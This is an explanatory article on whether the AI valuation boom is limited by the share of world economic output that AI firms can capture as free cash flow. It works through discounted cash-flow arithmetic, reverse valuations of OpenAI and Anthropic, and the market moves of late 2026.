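# Is the AI valuation boom limited by the share of economic output that AI firms can capture?

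## How is the value of AI companies tied to the size of the economy?

The AI valuation boom is the 2020s rise in the market value of companies that make AI chips, run data centres and train AI models. By October 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was the most valuable company in the world, with a valuation of $5 trillion (Marketplace, *Should Nvidia's $5 trillion valuation set off alarm bells?*, 2025). One argument is that the boom has a ceiling, because a company is worth only the cash it will eventually be able to pay its owners, and that cash has to come out of what the economy produces. The combined value of AI companies therefore depends on how much of the world's output they can keep.

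The argument rests on some arithmetic from finance, which is simple but easy to misapply.

### What a company is worth

A company's market capitalisation, its share price times its number of shares, is the market's estimate of what its equity, the owners' stake, is worth today. A share is valuable because it entitles the holder to part of whatever the company pays out. Those payments come from free cash flow, which is the revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. *Volatile stocks, stable capital spending, and the role of “factorless” income* (Horwich, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes free cash flow as the total flow of income that firms can return to investors. Investment is subtracted because a dollar spent on a data centre cannot also be paid as a dividend. A company can therefore report a large profit and still have negative free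 cash flow if it invests heavily enough.

Many shareholders plan to sell their shares rather than wait for the payments. Resale alone doesn't explain why a share has value, since the next buyer also needs a reason to pay. Prices can still exceed what the future payments are worth, and a period when they do is a bubble.

Cash that arrives later is worth less than cash today, because an investor could have put today's money to work in the meantime. If investors require a return of 9% a year, 100 dollars due in ten years is worth about 42 dollars now (100 divided by 1.09 ten times over). The required return is the discount rate, r, and the 42 dollars is the present value. Damodaran, in *Session 9*, a set of lecture slides on valuation, applies this to a listed firm, which has no fixed end date, by adding up the present values of its cash flows forever:

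V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here V is the value of the firm and CF₁ is next year's free cash flow. If the cash flow grows at a constant rate g that is smaller than r, the infinite sum equals CF₁/(r − g). With r at 9%, a firm that will have 100 dollars of free cash flow next year, growing at 4% a year, is worth 100/(0.09 − 0.04), or 2,000 dollars.

No firm can grow faster than the economy forever. NYU Stern's *The Stable Growth Rate* applies this limit to g, the growth rate that a valuation assumes will last forever, and Cornell and Gerger (2022), in *Long-run Growth Rates in Discounted Cash Flow Models*, treat it as a matter of mathematics. For example, if a firm's free cash flow were $0.5 trillion a year and grew at 15%, while world output were $120 trillion and grew at 4%, the firm's cash flow would exceed world output within 55 years. Fast growth can last a long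 time and be worth a great deal, but it has to slow down before then.

### A stock and a flow

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. People often compare company values with it. The headline of the Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2026), for example, described Nvidia as "now bigger than Japan". Such comparisons give a sense of scale, but they mix a flow with a stock. GDP is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while market capitalisation is a stock, a value at one moment that reflects the cash a company is expected to produce over many years. A family with an income of 60,000 dollars a year can reasonably own a house worth 400,000 dollars, and a company can likewise be worth more than a country produces in a year while taking in far less than that country's income.

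The ratio of market value to GDP is still useful, provided that one converts the stock into the yearly flow that would justify it. Suppose that the free cash flow of all AI firms together is a constant share of GDP. Call this the captured share, θ, and let Y be GDP in the coming year. AI firms then have θY of free cash flow next year, θY(1 + g) the year after, and so on, where g is now the growth rate of GDP. The present value of the whole stream is

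V = θY/(1 + r) × [1 + (1 + g)/(1 + r) + ((1 + g)/(1 + r))² + …]

The bracket is a geometric series that sums to (1 + r)/(r − g). The factor (1 + r) cancels, and dividing both sides by Y leaves

V/Y = θ/(r − g)

The ratio of AI firms' market value to GDP equals the share of GDP they capture, divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate.

World GDP is the natural choice for Y because the large AI firms sell worldwide. It was 118 trillion dollars in 2025, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecast that it will pass 128 trillion by the end of 2026. A round 120 trillion is therefore slightly low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

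| Combined value of AI firms | r − g | Free cash flow needed next year | Share of world GDP (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion dollars | 5% | 0.5 trillion | 0.4% |
| 100 trillion dollars | 5% | 5 trillion | 4.2% |
| 10 trillion dollars | 2% | 0.2 trillion | 0.2% |
| 100 trillion dollars | 2% | 2 trillion | 1.7% |

Using a GDP of $128 trillion lowers the required share of GDP only from 4.2% to 3.9%. The gap between the discount rate (r) and the growth rate (g) matters far more. If the gap is 5%, each dollar of yearly cash supports $20 of market value, so a $100 trillion valuation requires $5 trillion a year. If the gap is 2%, each dollar supports $50, and the same valuation requires $2 trillion a year. Analysts can't observe this gap directly, so two who agree on all of AI firms' future earnings can still differ by a factor of 2.5 on what the firms are worth.

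### What the relation assumes

The formula works only if r and g are constant and r is greater than g. If g were equal to or greater than r, the sum would be infinite and the formula would give no ceiling. The two rates must also either both include inflation or both exclude it.

A constant θ is the least realistic assumption. AI firms are spending heavily now in the hope of profiting later, so the share they capture would start low or negative and then rise. The longer the delay, the larger the share they would eventually need to justify the same valuation. Suppose that AI firms as a group have no free cash flow for ten years and a constant share of GDP from then on, with r at 9% and g at 4%. To be worth 100 trillion dollars today, they would need about 6.7% of world GDP from the eleventh year onward, compared with 4.2% if the cash flow started immediately. Because the economy would also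 have grown, 6.7% of GDP would be nearly 12 trillion dollars in the eleventh year.

Today's shareholders own only part of the stream, because θ also covers AI firms that nobody has founded yet. They also have to share it with whoever supplies new money. Mason, in *Profits, Payouts and Equity Prices, Part 1*, counts the payouts of the whole corporate sector as dividends plus share buybacks, minus new share issues, because shareholders who buy new shares are giving cash back to companies. Lenders also have a claim, which comes before that of shareholders. θ/(r − g) is therefore a generous estimate of what the shares of existing firms can be worth.

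Economists have applied much the same reasoning to whole stock markets, where long records let them check it. *Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2025) values American corporations since 1929 by the cash that flows to their owners. In Horwich's account, one part of that cash, the income left after payments to labour and capital, topped 1.34 trillion dollars in 2024. The paper assumes that this income will stay a constant share of what corporations produce and multiplies it by 26.37, which gives 35.4 trillion of the 81 trillion dollars at which it values the whole sector. That multiple corresponds to an r − g of 3.8%, between the two cases in the table.

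They also found that valuations and free cash flow have broadly moved together, especially since the Second World War. *The big bang* (Kuvshinov and Zimmermann, 2022) reports a compatible result for 17 advanced economies. Stock market value roughly tripled relative to GDP after the 1980s, mainly because the profits of listed firms doubled as a share of GDP. In the terms used here, V/Y rose mainly because θ did. This is good evidence that the captured share matters for the market as a whole over decades. It is weaker evidence about a single industry, because that industry's prices can rise much faster than its cash flow for years without the gap being visible in figures for the whole market.

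### What goes into the captured share

A number like 4.2% of world GDP is hard to judge as it stands. It helps to write θ as the product of three fractions:

θ = a × m × c

Here a is the share of output that depends on AI, and m is the share of that output left as free cash flow after wages, materials, taxes and investment, whichever firm receives it. The share of this cash that goes to AI firms is c. The rest goes to banks, drug companies, retailers and other businesses that use AI.

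Suppose, using invented but not outlandish numbers, that 40% of world output depends on AI, 20% of that output is left as free cash flow, and AI firms collect 50% of that cash. Then θ is 4%, almost enough to support a combined value of $100 trillion at an r − g of 5%. If the fractions are instead 20%, 10% and 20%, θ is 0.4% and the same firms are worth about $10 trillion. Together, these three undramatic changes reduce the value by 90%.

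AI optimists tend to argue about a. But nearly all modern output depends on electricity, and power companies keep only a small part of the world's cash. The fraction c can stay small for AI companies in the same way. A bank that runs on AI models had profits before it adopted them, and it keeps those profits except for what its AI supplier can charge. *The Economics of AI Scale*, an analysis by the asset manager PIMCO, identifies a similar assumption in market valuations, that the AI industry will be able to capture at least some of the value AI creates. If competition forces AI prices down, and the firms using AI cut their own prices in turn, consumers get the gain and it appears in nobody's free cash flow, so m is low as well.

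### Adding up the AI firms

Comparing θ with real figures requires adding up figures from many companies, most of which sell to one another. Suppose users pay an AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models, 100 dollars. The developer pays 60 of this to a hyperscaler, one of the large cloud companies that rent out data centres, and the hyperscaler spends 40 on chips. The three firms report revenues of 100, 60 and 40 dollars. These add up to 200 dollars, although users paid only 100, because the total counts some of the same money more than once.

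GDP avoids this because, according to FRED, it is the sum of value added, which is what each producer sells minus what it bought from other producers to make it. Profits avoid it too. After paying its supplier, the developer keeps 40, the hyperscaler keeps 20 and the chipmaker keeps 40, which adds up to the original 100. Each firm still has to pay wages and other costs out of what it keeps, so the combined profit cannot exceed what the users paid, however long the chain is.

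Profit and cash flow can differ in timing, though. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, a guide to the AI build-out, describes the revenues of chipmakers and their suppliers as a direct function of what the cloud companies spend on investment. Suppose a hyperscaler buys 40 dollars of chips that last four years, and no user has paid for anything yet. The chipmaker, which pays 10 dollars in wages, books a profit of 30 at once. The hyperscaler spreads the cost over the life of the chips and books a loss of only 10 in the first year. Their combined profit that year is 20, but their combined free cash flow is minus 10, because the only money that has left the group is the wages. Over four years the two measures come to the same total, but during a building boom combined profits look healthier than combined cash flow, so free cash flow is the safer quantity for θ.

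Quoting a "total addressable market", meaning all the sales a company could in principle compete for, invites similar confusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave investors a figure of 30 trillion dollars. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) compared this with the value of the US stock market, which is measured at a point in time rather than per year. It also quoted Fred Hickey, who thought the claim absurd because annual US GDP is 32.5 trillion. Hickey's comparison is better because both figures are yearly, but it is still imperfect, because sales include purchases between firms that GDP leaves out, and Anthropic's customers are not all American. An addressable market also can't be used directly as a measure of θ, because a company wins only part of its market and keeps only part of its sales as free cash flow. A company that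 won a tenth of 30 trillion in sales and kept a fifth of that as free cash flow would have 0.6 trillion a year.

Adding up market values also involves double counting, because AI firms own shares in each other. Coggan (2026) writes in *Trillion dollar man* that Nvidia has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic and has bought stakes in data-centre companies. If a chipmaker's own business is worth $4 trillion and it also owns a tenth of a developer worth $1 trillion, its market value should be $4.1 trillion. The two companies' market values then add up to $5.1 trillion, but outside investors hold claims on businesses worth only $5 trillion. A tenth of the developer's future cash is counted twice, through its own shares and through the chipmaker's. Subtracting the firms' holdings in one another corrects the total before it is compared with θ/(r − g).

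Coggan points out that these stakes also help the recipients buy more chips. When a recipient spends a chipmaker's investment on that company's chips, the chipmaker's revenue rises, but no cash enters the group from outside.

### Does the ceiling matter?

Few people dispute this arithmetic. They disagree about whether it restrains prices in practice.

Those who think the size of the economy limits AI valuations ask where the revenue will come from. On the assumptions in Hausmann and Velasco's *The real question about the world's AI future*, eleven firms at the centre of the boom would need about 2.4 trillion dollars of additional revenue a year from outside the United States by 2036 to justify their valuations. The two economists do not call this impossible, but foreign customers would have to earn the dollars to pay the firms, and governments would want to tax profits of that size, so shareholders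 might end up with less than the valuations imply.

Investors may also value each company as if it will win. Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue in *The Big Market Delusion* that large new markets attract overconfident founders and investors, and that the companies become overpriced as a group even if a few deserve their price. For example, Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, calculated the revenue that each listed online advertising company would need in 2025 to justify its August 2015 share price. The total was $523 billion, which exceeded his own optimistic projection of $466 billion for the entire online advertising market in 2025.

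But that limit was a forecast, and a larger advertising market would have raised it. The other side takes roughly the same view of the AI ceiling, accepting that it exists but considering it too high or too easily moved to help much in judging today's prices. At an r − g of 5%, every 1% of world GDP that AI firms capture supports 24 trillion dollars of market value, and at 2% it supports 60 trillion. AI firms can therefore have enormous valuations while capturing a modest share of output. The Irish Times, in the same headline that compared Nvidia with Japan, wrote that Nvidia's valuation "looks modest".

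World output may not stay near 120 trillion dollars either. *The $500 Trillion AI Bet Depends on Energy, Infrastructure, and Policy* (Lian, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejecting the idea that it is "somehow limited at a hundred trillion dollars". Huang expects AI to raise it to as much as 500 trillion. At that size, 5 trillion dollars a year of free cash flow would be 1% of output instead of 4.2%. The growth would have to come soon enough to add much to present value, and faster growth tends to raise r as well. The ceiling could still bind even if output reached 500 trillion. If most of the gain went to customers, θ would fall as output rose, and AI firms could end up with little more cash than in the smaller economy.

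## How large are AI valuations now, and what revenue would they require?

Nvidia closed on 25 November 2026 at a value of $3.61 trillion, making it the world's third most valuable company, behind Apple and Microsoft. Thirteen months earlier it had ranked first, at $5 trillion. *Nvidia опустилась на третье место в списке крупнейших компаний мира* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, also gives that day's values for three large hyperscalers.

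Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). On 4 December the shares traded 45% higher (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

OpenAI is private, so it has no daily market price. Its March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) uses this figure to study what such valuations require. In the autumn, OpenAI sought new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Forlini reports that it has since lowered both the valuation and the amount it is seeking, and is struggling to raise even the reduced amount of $20 billion.

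| Company | Market value | Date (2026) | Relative to US GDP | Relative to world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.64 trillion | 25 November | 11.2% | 2.8% |
| Nvidia | $3.61 trillion | 25 November | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Alphabet | $3.34 trillion | 25 November | 10.3% | 2.6% |
| Amazon | $2.64 trillion | 25 November | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | about $2.2 trillion | 4 December | 6.8% | 1.7% |
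| OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | 31 March | 2.6% | 0.7% |

Together the six companies are worth about $16.3 trillion, or half of US GDP and 13% of world GDP. At an r − g of 5%, that value requires about $0.8 trillion of free cash flow a year, or 0.6% of world GDP. The percentages use a US GDP of $32.5 trillion and the International Monetary Fund's forecast of $128 trillion for world GDP in 2026.

The total overstates what investors are paying for AI. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon earned large profits from office software, advertising and shopping before the boom, and would keep earning them without it. It also includes some value twice, because hyperscalers have invested in Anthropic.

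### The fall of October and November 2026

These values are well below those of early October. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, reached its record on 6 October, when its members were worth a total of roughly $70 trillion. *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they lost about $8 trillion by 20 November and regained about $3 trillion on 23 November alone. Ten companies made up 40% of the index, and eight of them were technology companies, so doubts about AI were enough to move the whole market.

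The selling began over doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. Credit then tightened, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November amid a scandal, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day, although the company had just reported its first quarter with more than $100 billion in revenue and raised its forecast for 2027.

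By then Nvidia was 47.5% below its October peak and the S&P 500 was 11.6% below, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Bomey puts Nvidia's loss in value at more than $2.5 trillion since 6 October, while Николаев (2026), in *Nvidia покинула топ-3 самых крупных компаний*, gives about $1.04 trillion since Huang's departure. Nvidia's value after the fall was $3.03 trillion, according to Николаев. If that was 47.5% below the peak, the peak was near $5.8 trillion and the loss about $2.7 trillion, a third of what the entire S&P 500 lost.

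Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose 33% in a day. AI shares kept recovering into December, and the S&P 500 reached 7,404 points on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December the index fell 1.47% to 7,297. That day investors read that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. Nvidia closed down 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) gives the loss an hour before the close, which was 8.1%.

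Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day and closed at about $97. The next day they dropped to $88.91, 7% above the offer price. By 4 December they were at about $120, and they held roughly steady while Nvidia and other AI suppliers fell.

Investors' expectations of future profits may not have changed at all for the market as a whole. The multiple that Atkeson and colleagues use for American corporations corresponds to a gap between the discount rate and the growth rate (r − g) of 3.8%. If that gap widened to 4.3%, the same cash flows would be worth 11.6% less, which accounts for the market's whole fall. For Nvidia, a gap of 5% would have to widen to 9.5% to cut its value by 47.5%, and interest rates did not rise nearly that much in six weeks. Investors must have lowered their estimate of Nvidia's future cash flows, or come to see them as much riskier, and then partly reversed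 that judgment when one man returned to his job.

### The Buffett indicator

The Buffett indicator, a common measure of how highly the whole market is valued, is the market value of all listed US companies divided by US GDP. The investor Warren Buffett proposed it in 2001 and warned that people who buy shares when it approaches 200% are "playing with fire". In autumn 2026 it reached a record of 230% to 240%.

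The usual modern version of the measure, which uses the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of US shares, peaked at 137% in 2000, during the previous great technology boom. A version closer to Buffett's own method peaked at 159% that year. The 2026 record is therefore 44% to 75% higher than the 2000 peak, depending on the version. As a rough check on the recent figures, the companies in the S&P 500 alone were worth 215% of US GDP on 6 October, about 190% on 20 November and about 200% after the rebound.

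The indicator is the ratio V/Y for the whole US market, so the formula θ/(r − g) applies to it. With r − g held at 3.8%, a reading of 235% requires free cash flow of 8.9% of US GDP, compared with 5.2% or 6.0% at the 2000 peak, depending on the measure. A higher reading can be reasonable if companies keep more of what the economy produces or if investors accept lower returns.

Part of the increase also comes from what the ratio leaves out. US companies earn a good deal of their profit abroad, but the denominator excludes foreign output. The numerator includes only listed companies, so Anthropic's value added nothing to the indicator until 19 November and almost 7 percentage points by 4 December, though its business was much the same on both dates.

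### Working backwards from the price

Unlike the indicator, a reverse valuation estimates how much AI companies would have to sell. It starts from a company's price and solves for the revenue that would justify it. Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, did this for OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

The method extends the present-value sum to a company that is losing money now. Write P for the price, Rₜ for revenue in year t, and mₜ for the cash margin, meaning the fraction of that year's revenue left as free cash flow. As before, r is the discount rate, and g is now the growth rate of the company's cash flow after year ten. In the main version of the calculation,

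P = m₁R₁/(1 + r) + m₂R₂/(1 + r)² + … + m₁₀R₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + m₁₀R₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

The first ten terms are the present values of the cash from each of the next ten years. The last term is the value of all later cash, assuming it grows at a constant rate forever.

OpenAI was priced at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, and Anthropic at $965 billion in its May 2026 round. Their starting revenues are $24 billion and $47 billion a year, which are the sales each company reported at the time, scaled up to a full year. In the calculation, revenue grows by the same percentage every year, the margin rises in a straight line from −10% to its mature level in year ten, and g is 2%. Only R₁₀ is then unknown, because R₁₀ and the starting revenue together determine the revenue of every year between.

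Peterson's reference case assumes a discount rate of 15% and a mature margin of 25%. Under those assumptions, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten to justify its price. A quarter of that revenue is $330 billion of free cash flow, which grows 2% to $337 billion the following year. Dividing $337 billion by 13%, the 15% discount rate minus the 2% growth rate, gives $2.59 trillion as the value in year ten of all later cash. Discounting that over ten years at 15% divides it by 4.05, for a value of $640 billion today. The cash from the first ten years supplies the other $212 billion of the price.

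By the same method, Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion in annual revenue, so it and OpenAI together need $2.79 trillion. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 49% a year for a decade, and Anthropic's 41%. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% mature margin, the combined requirement falls to $733 billion a year, and the required growth rates fall to 31% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic.

Roughly three quarters of the value in the reference case comes from cash flows after year ten, and closer to four fifths in the cheaper case. Buyers at these prices are therefore relying mostly on cash from the late 2030s and beyond, when the companies would have to be enormous and still hard to compete with. If competition eliminated half of that later value, the combined revenue needed in year ten would rise from $2.79 trillion to about $4.56 trillion. Delaying the first positive cash flow until year seven would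 raise the required revenue only to $3.07 trillion.

### Which assumptions do the work

The two headline results differ by a factor of almost four, and the discount rate explains more of the difference than the margin does. Lowering the rate alone from 15% to 10% cuts the required revenue to $1.21 trillion, while raising the margin alone from 25% to 40% cuts it to $1.68 trillion.

Neither rate is unreasonable for a young company. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua, so a 10% rate adds about five percentage points a year for risk and a 15% rate adds about ten. But the formula applies the same rate forever, and investors would probably accept a lower return from a company with $330 billion of dependable free cash flow. If they discounted OpenAI's cash at 15% for ten years and then valued the mature company with an r of 9% and a g of 4%, it would need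 only about $0.58 trillion of revenue in year ten. The reference case requires $1.32 trillion, which is too harsh in this respect.

The reference path is too optimistic about OpenAI's first five years. It assumes that OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion over that period, but the company has projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report that Peterson cites. Using that deficit in the first five years raises OpenAI's requirement to $1.63 trillion.

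### What the higher prices require

The spring prices are out of date. Peterson also tested $1.43 trillion for OpenAI, the value then under discussion, and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which some investors expected at its listing. Anthropic listed below $2 trillion but had passed it by 4 December. OpenAI has not reached $1.43 trillion, so the middle row of the table is closest to early December prices.

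| Prices of OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue needed in 2036 (15% rate, 25% margin) | Relative to world GDP | Revenue needed in 2036 (10% rate, 40% margin) | Relative to world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.852 trillion and $0.965 trillion | $2.79 trillion | 1.5% | $0.73 trillion | 0.4% |
| $0.852 trillion and $2 trillion | $4.44 trillion | 2.3% | $1.17 trillion | 0.6% |
| $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | $5.37 trillion | 2.8% | $1.41 trillion | 0.7% |

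The GDP columns assume that world output grows 4% a year in nominal terms, from $128 trillion to about $190 trillion in 2036. The captured share θ measures free cash flow, and on that basis the first row comes to about 0.4% of world GDP in the reference case and 0.15% in the cheaper one.

So the size of the world economy does not rule out these two valuations. A tighter limit is the amount people and businesses will spend on AI. Peterson considers three possible totals for worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036, including work that an AI system completes for a customer. At the spring prices, the reference case would require OpenAI and Anthropic to collect 28% of a $10 trillion total, 56% of a $5 trillion total, or 140% of a $2 trillion total, which is impossible. In the cheaper case, the shares are 7%, 15% and 37%. For comparison, the research firm Gartner forecast $1.04 trillion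 of such spending in 2026, using a somewhat different definition.

A 56% share is a lot for two companies, because part of what customers spend will go to consultants, software firms and other businesses that build on the models, and all AI developers will divide the rest. If developers received 80% of the total, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 70% of the developers' portion to reach 56%, while competing with Google, Amazon, Chinese developers and any companies that enter the market in the next ten years.

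Subscriptions would supply only a small part of the required revenue. Peterson assumes that OpenAI has 200 million paying consumers, up from the more than 50 million it reported in February 2026, and 100 million business seats, up from 9 million. At list prices, these would bring in about $53 billion a year. OpenAI would need another $295 billion a year in the cheaper case, or $1.27 trillion in the reference case, from customers who pay by usage. Such usage could grow very large if AI agents take over whole jobs, but it is the part of the calculation with the least historical evidence.

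Investors may also expect income from other businesses, such as advertising, royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover, or stakes in service companies. But even a business as large as the consulting firm Accenture would add little. Accenture generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what OpenAI would need in year ten of the reference case.

### Nvidia's share of all profits

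Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, made a simpler calculation for Nvidia in CounterPunch's *When Does the AI Bubble Burst?* (2026). Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion in March. For shareholders to earn 10% a year, it would have to be worth about $12.5 trillion in ten years. Baker assumed that the shares would then sell for 20 times yearly profit, which is high for a mature company, so Nvidia would need after-tax profits of about $620 billion in 2036. That is almost 15% of the after-tax profits that the Congressional Budget Office projects for the entire US economy. Baker puts Alphabet's current share at about 4.6%.

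Baker thinks even this understates the problem. If such an outcome is possible but unlikely, investors should want a return of 15% or 20% for taking the risk, and Nvidia would then need 25% or 30% of all US profits. The calculation gives about 23% and 35%, so his figures are rough, but his point still holds.

At the lower valuation of $3.61 trillion on 25 November, a 10% return requires about $470 billion of profit, or 11% of the US total, compared with about 18% at the October peak. The calculation also makes the requirement look larger than it is, for two reasons. Baker assumes the whole return comes from a rising share price, but Nvidia can also pay dividends and buy back shares. Baker also compares Nvidia's profit only with US profits, although Nvidia sells worldwide. Even so, $470 billion of annual profit would exceed Nvidia's revenue, which was running at roughly $400 billion a year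 in November.

AI developers' revenue has to cover Nvidia's profit, so the $470 billion cannot simply be added to the $2.79 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic need.

### How far the companies have come

OpenAI ended November 2026 with revenue of about $50 billion a year, twice the figure in Peterson's calculation. Doubling both companies' starting revenue lowers the revenue they would need in the reference case by only 2% to 3%. From $50 billion, OpenAI's revenue would need to grow about 38% a year for ten years in the reference case and about 21% a year in the cheaper case.

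OpenAI's recent growth has been uneven. Landymore reports that revenue rose 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, then stayed flat for two months, leaving it about 20% below the company's target. Two months is a short time, and the poor reception of one model explains part of the stall. OpenAI says that its revenue from businesses doubled in pace during the third quarter. But the price depends almost entirely on growth. If OpenAI's revenue settled at $50 billion and then grew only 2% a year, with a 40% margin from the start and a 10% discount rate, the company would be worth about $250 billion, less than a third of its March price.

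The margin is even further from the assumed path. According to Forlini, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, nearly a year's revenue at the current pace. Its cash margin is therefore around −90% or worse, while the calculation starts at −10%. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If $45 billion of the projected $278 billion deficit falls in 2026, about $233 billion would remain for the next four years, about $100 billion more than OpenAI holds. New investors or lenders would have to supply the difference, at the expense of today's shareholders.

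OpenAI has projected revenue of $350 billion for 2030, while the reference path requires only about $178 billion in its fifth year. Revenue would have to grow by about 63% a year to rise from $50 billion to the projected level.

Anthropic has grown faster from a lower base. In 2025 it had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. By May 2026 its revenue was running above $47 billion a year, and in September it told investors to expect a second consecutive quarter of positive adjusted operating income. That measure leaves out some costs, and Peterson finds no public figures that would convert it into free cash flow. In October the company reported rapid but slowing growth, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*.

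To justify a price of $2 trillion, Anthropic would need $3.12 trillion of revenue in year ten in the reference case, or $820 billion in the less demanding case. Its revenue would have to grow from the May figure by 52% a year in the first case or 33% in the second. Reuters reported a company forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which is above even the faster path's figure of about $165 billion in year three. Meeting that forecast would still not settle whether the price is justified, because most of the value depends on what happens long after 2028.

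Anthropic's purchase commitments make a revenue shortfall more dangerous. It has promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over about a decade, and it must pay roughly 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the total is about $52 billion a year, more than a year's revenue at the May pace. If demand keeps growing, the contracts secure the computers Anthropic needs to meet it. But many of its large customers reportedly lack long-term contracts and can cut their spending quickly. In 2025, two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue.

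OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable. Companies annualise revenue by scaling up sales from a short period to a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does this. Developers may also differ in whether they count the full price of a sale made through a cloud company or only the part they receive. Almost half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees.

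### What a reverse valuation cannot show

These calculations don't show what investors believe, because a price of $852 billion is consistent with $1.32 trillion of revenue at one set of rates and margins and with $347 billion at another. Peterson therefore treats the prices as targets and takes no position on whether they are right.

The price of a funding round may not be an estimate of what the whole business is worth. New investors often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. Some investors also sell computing services to the company, and they may accept a high share price because they expect to earn part of the money back as suppliers.

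Solving for a single future is also a problem because a share price is closer to an average over many futures, some very good and some worthless. Suppose that OpenAI has an even chance of succeeding or ending up worth nothing. A price of $852 billion then makes sense only if success would be worth about $1.7 trillion today. At a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the revenue needed in the successful case doubles to roughly $700 billion. An analyst can allow for the same risk by raising the discount rate. Discounting at 15% instead of 10% makes a payment in ten years worth 36% less, the same reduction as a 36% chance of never receiving it. Part of the gap between the $733 billion and the $2.79 trillion is therefore an allowance for failure, and an analyst who uses the higher rate and also marks the result down for the chance of failure counts that risk twice.

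## How much could AI add to the profits of the whole economy?

A reverse valuation starts from a company's price. We can also start from the whole economy by estimating how much richer AI will make it, working out how much of the gain will go to owners of capital, and comparing that amount with the rise in AI firms' value.

Capital income is the part of output that goes to profits, interest and rent instead of wages. As a matter of accounting, AI firms together can gain only the extra capital income that AI creates, minus what the users of AI keep, plus what AI firms take from other firms and from workers. For example, if AI raises capital income by $100 billion a year and the banks and retailers that use it keep $40 billion, AI firms gain $60 billion. To gain $150 billion, they would have to take another $90 billion that other firms or workers now receive.

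The investment bank Goldman Sachs made two such comparisons in autumn 2025. Both relied on the same estimate of capital income, but the bank used the first to defend AI spending and the second to warn about share prices.

### From productivity to profit

In October 2025 Joseph Briggs and colleagues at the bank estimated that AI would bring American owners of capital extra income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Their note, quoted in *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025), argued that companies were not investing too much in AI.

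The bank had forecast that AI would raise annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. Compounding 1.5% ten times gives 16%, and the bank uses roughly 15%. If people work as many hours as before, GDP would be about 15% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI.

eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* (2025) gives the total benefit to the US economy as $20 trillion, so the $8 trillion of capital income is 40% of it. Simple assumptions come close to both numbers. Take a US GDP of $30.5 trillion in 2025, growing 4% a year, and a discount rate of 9%. Let AI add 1.5% to output in the first year, 3% in the second, and so on up to 15% in the tenth and every later year.

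| Years counted | Present value of extra output | Capital's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | $18 trillion | $7 trillion |
| First 15 | $31 trillion | $12 trillion |
| All future years | $78 trillion | $31 trillion |

The $8 trillion therefore looks like a total for the next decade or so, and investingLive (2025) describes it as income over 10 to 15 years. A ten-year total is too low a ceiling on share values, because those also depend on cash earned later. The $31 trillion is much too high a ceiling, because much of it pays for investment or goes to landlords, lenders and unlisted businesses.

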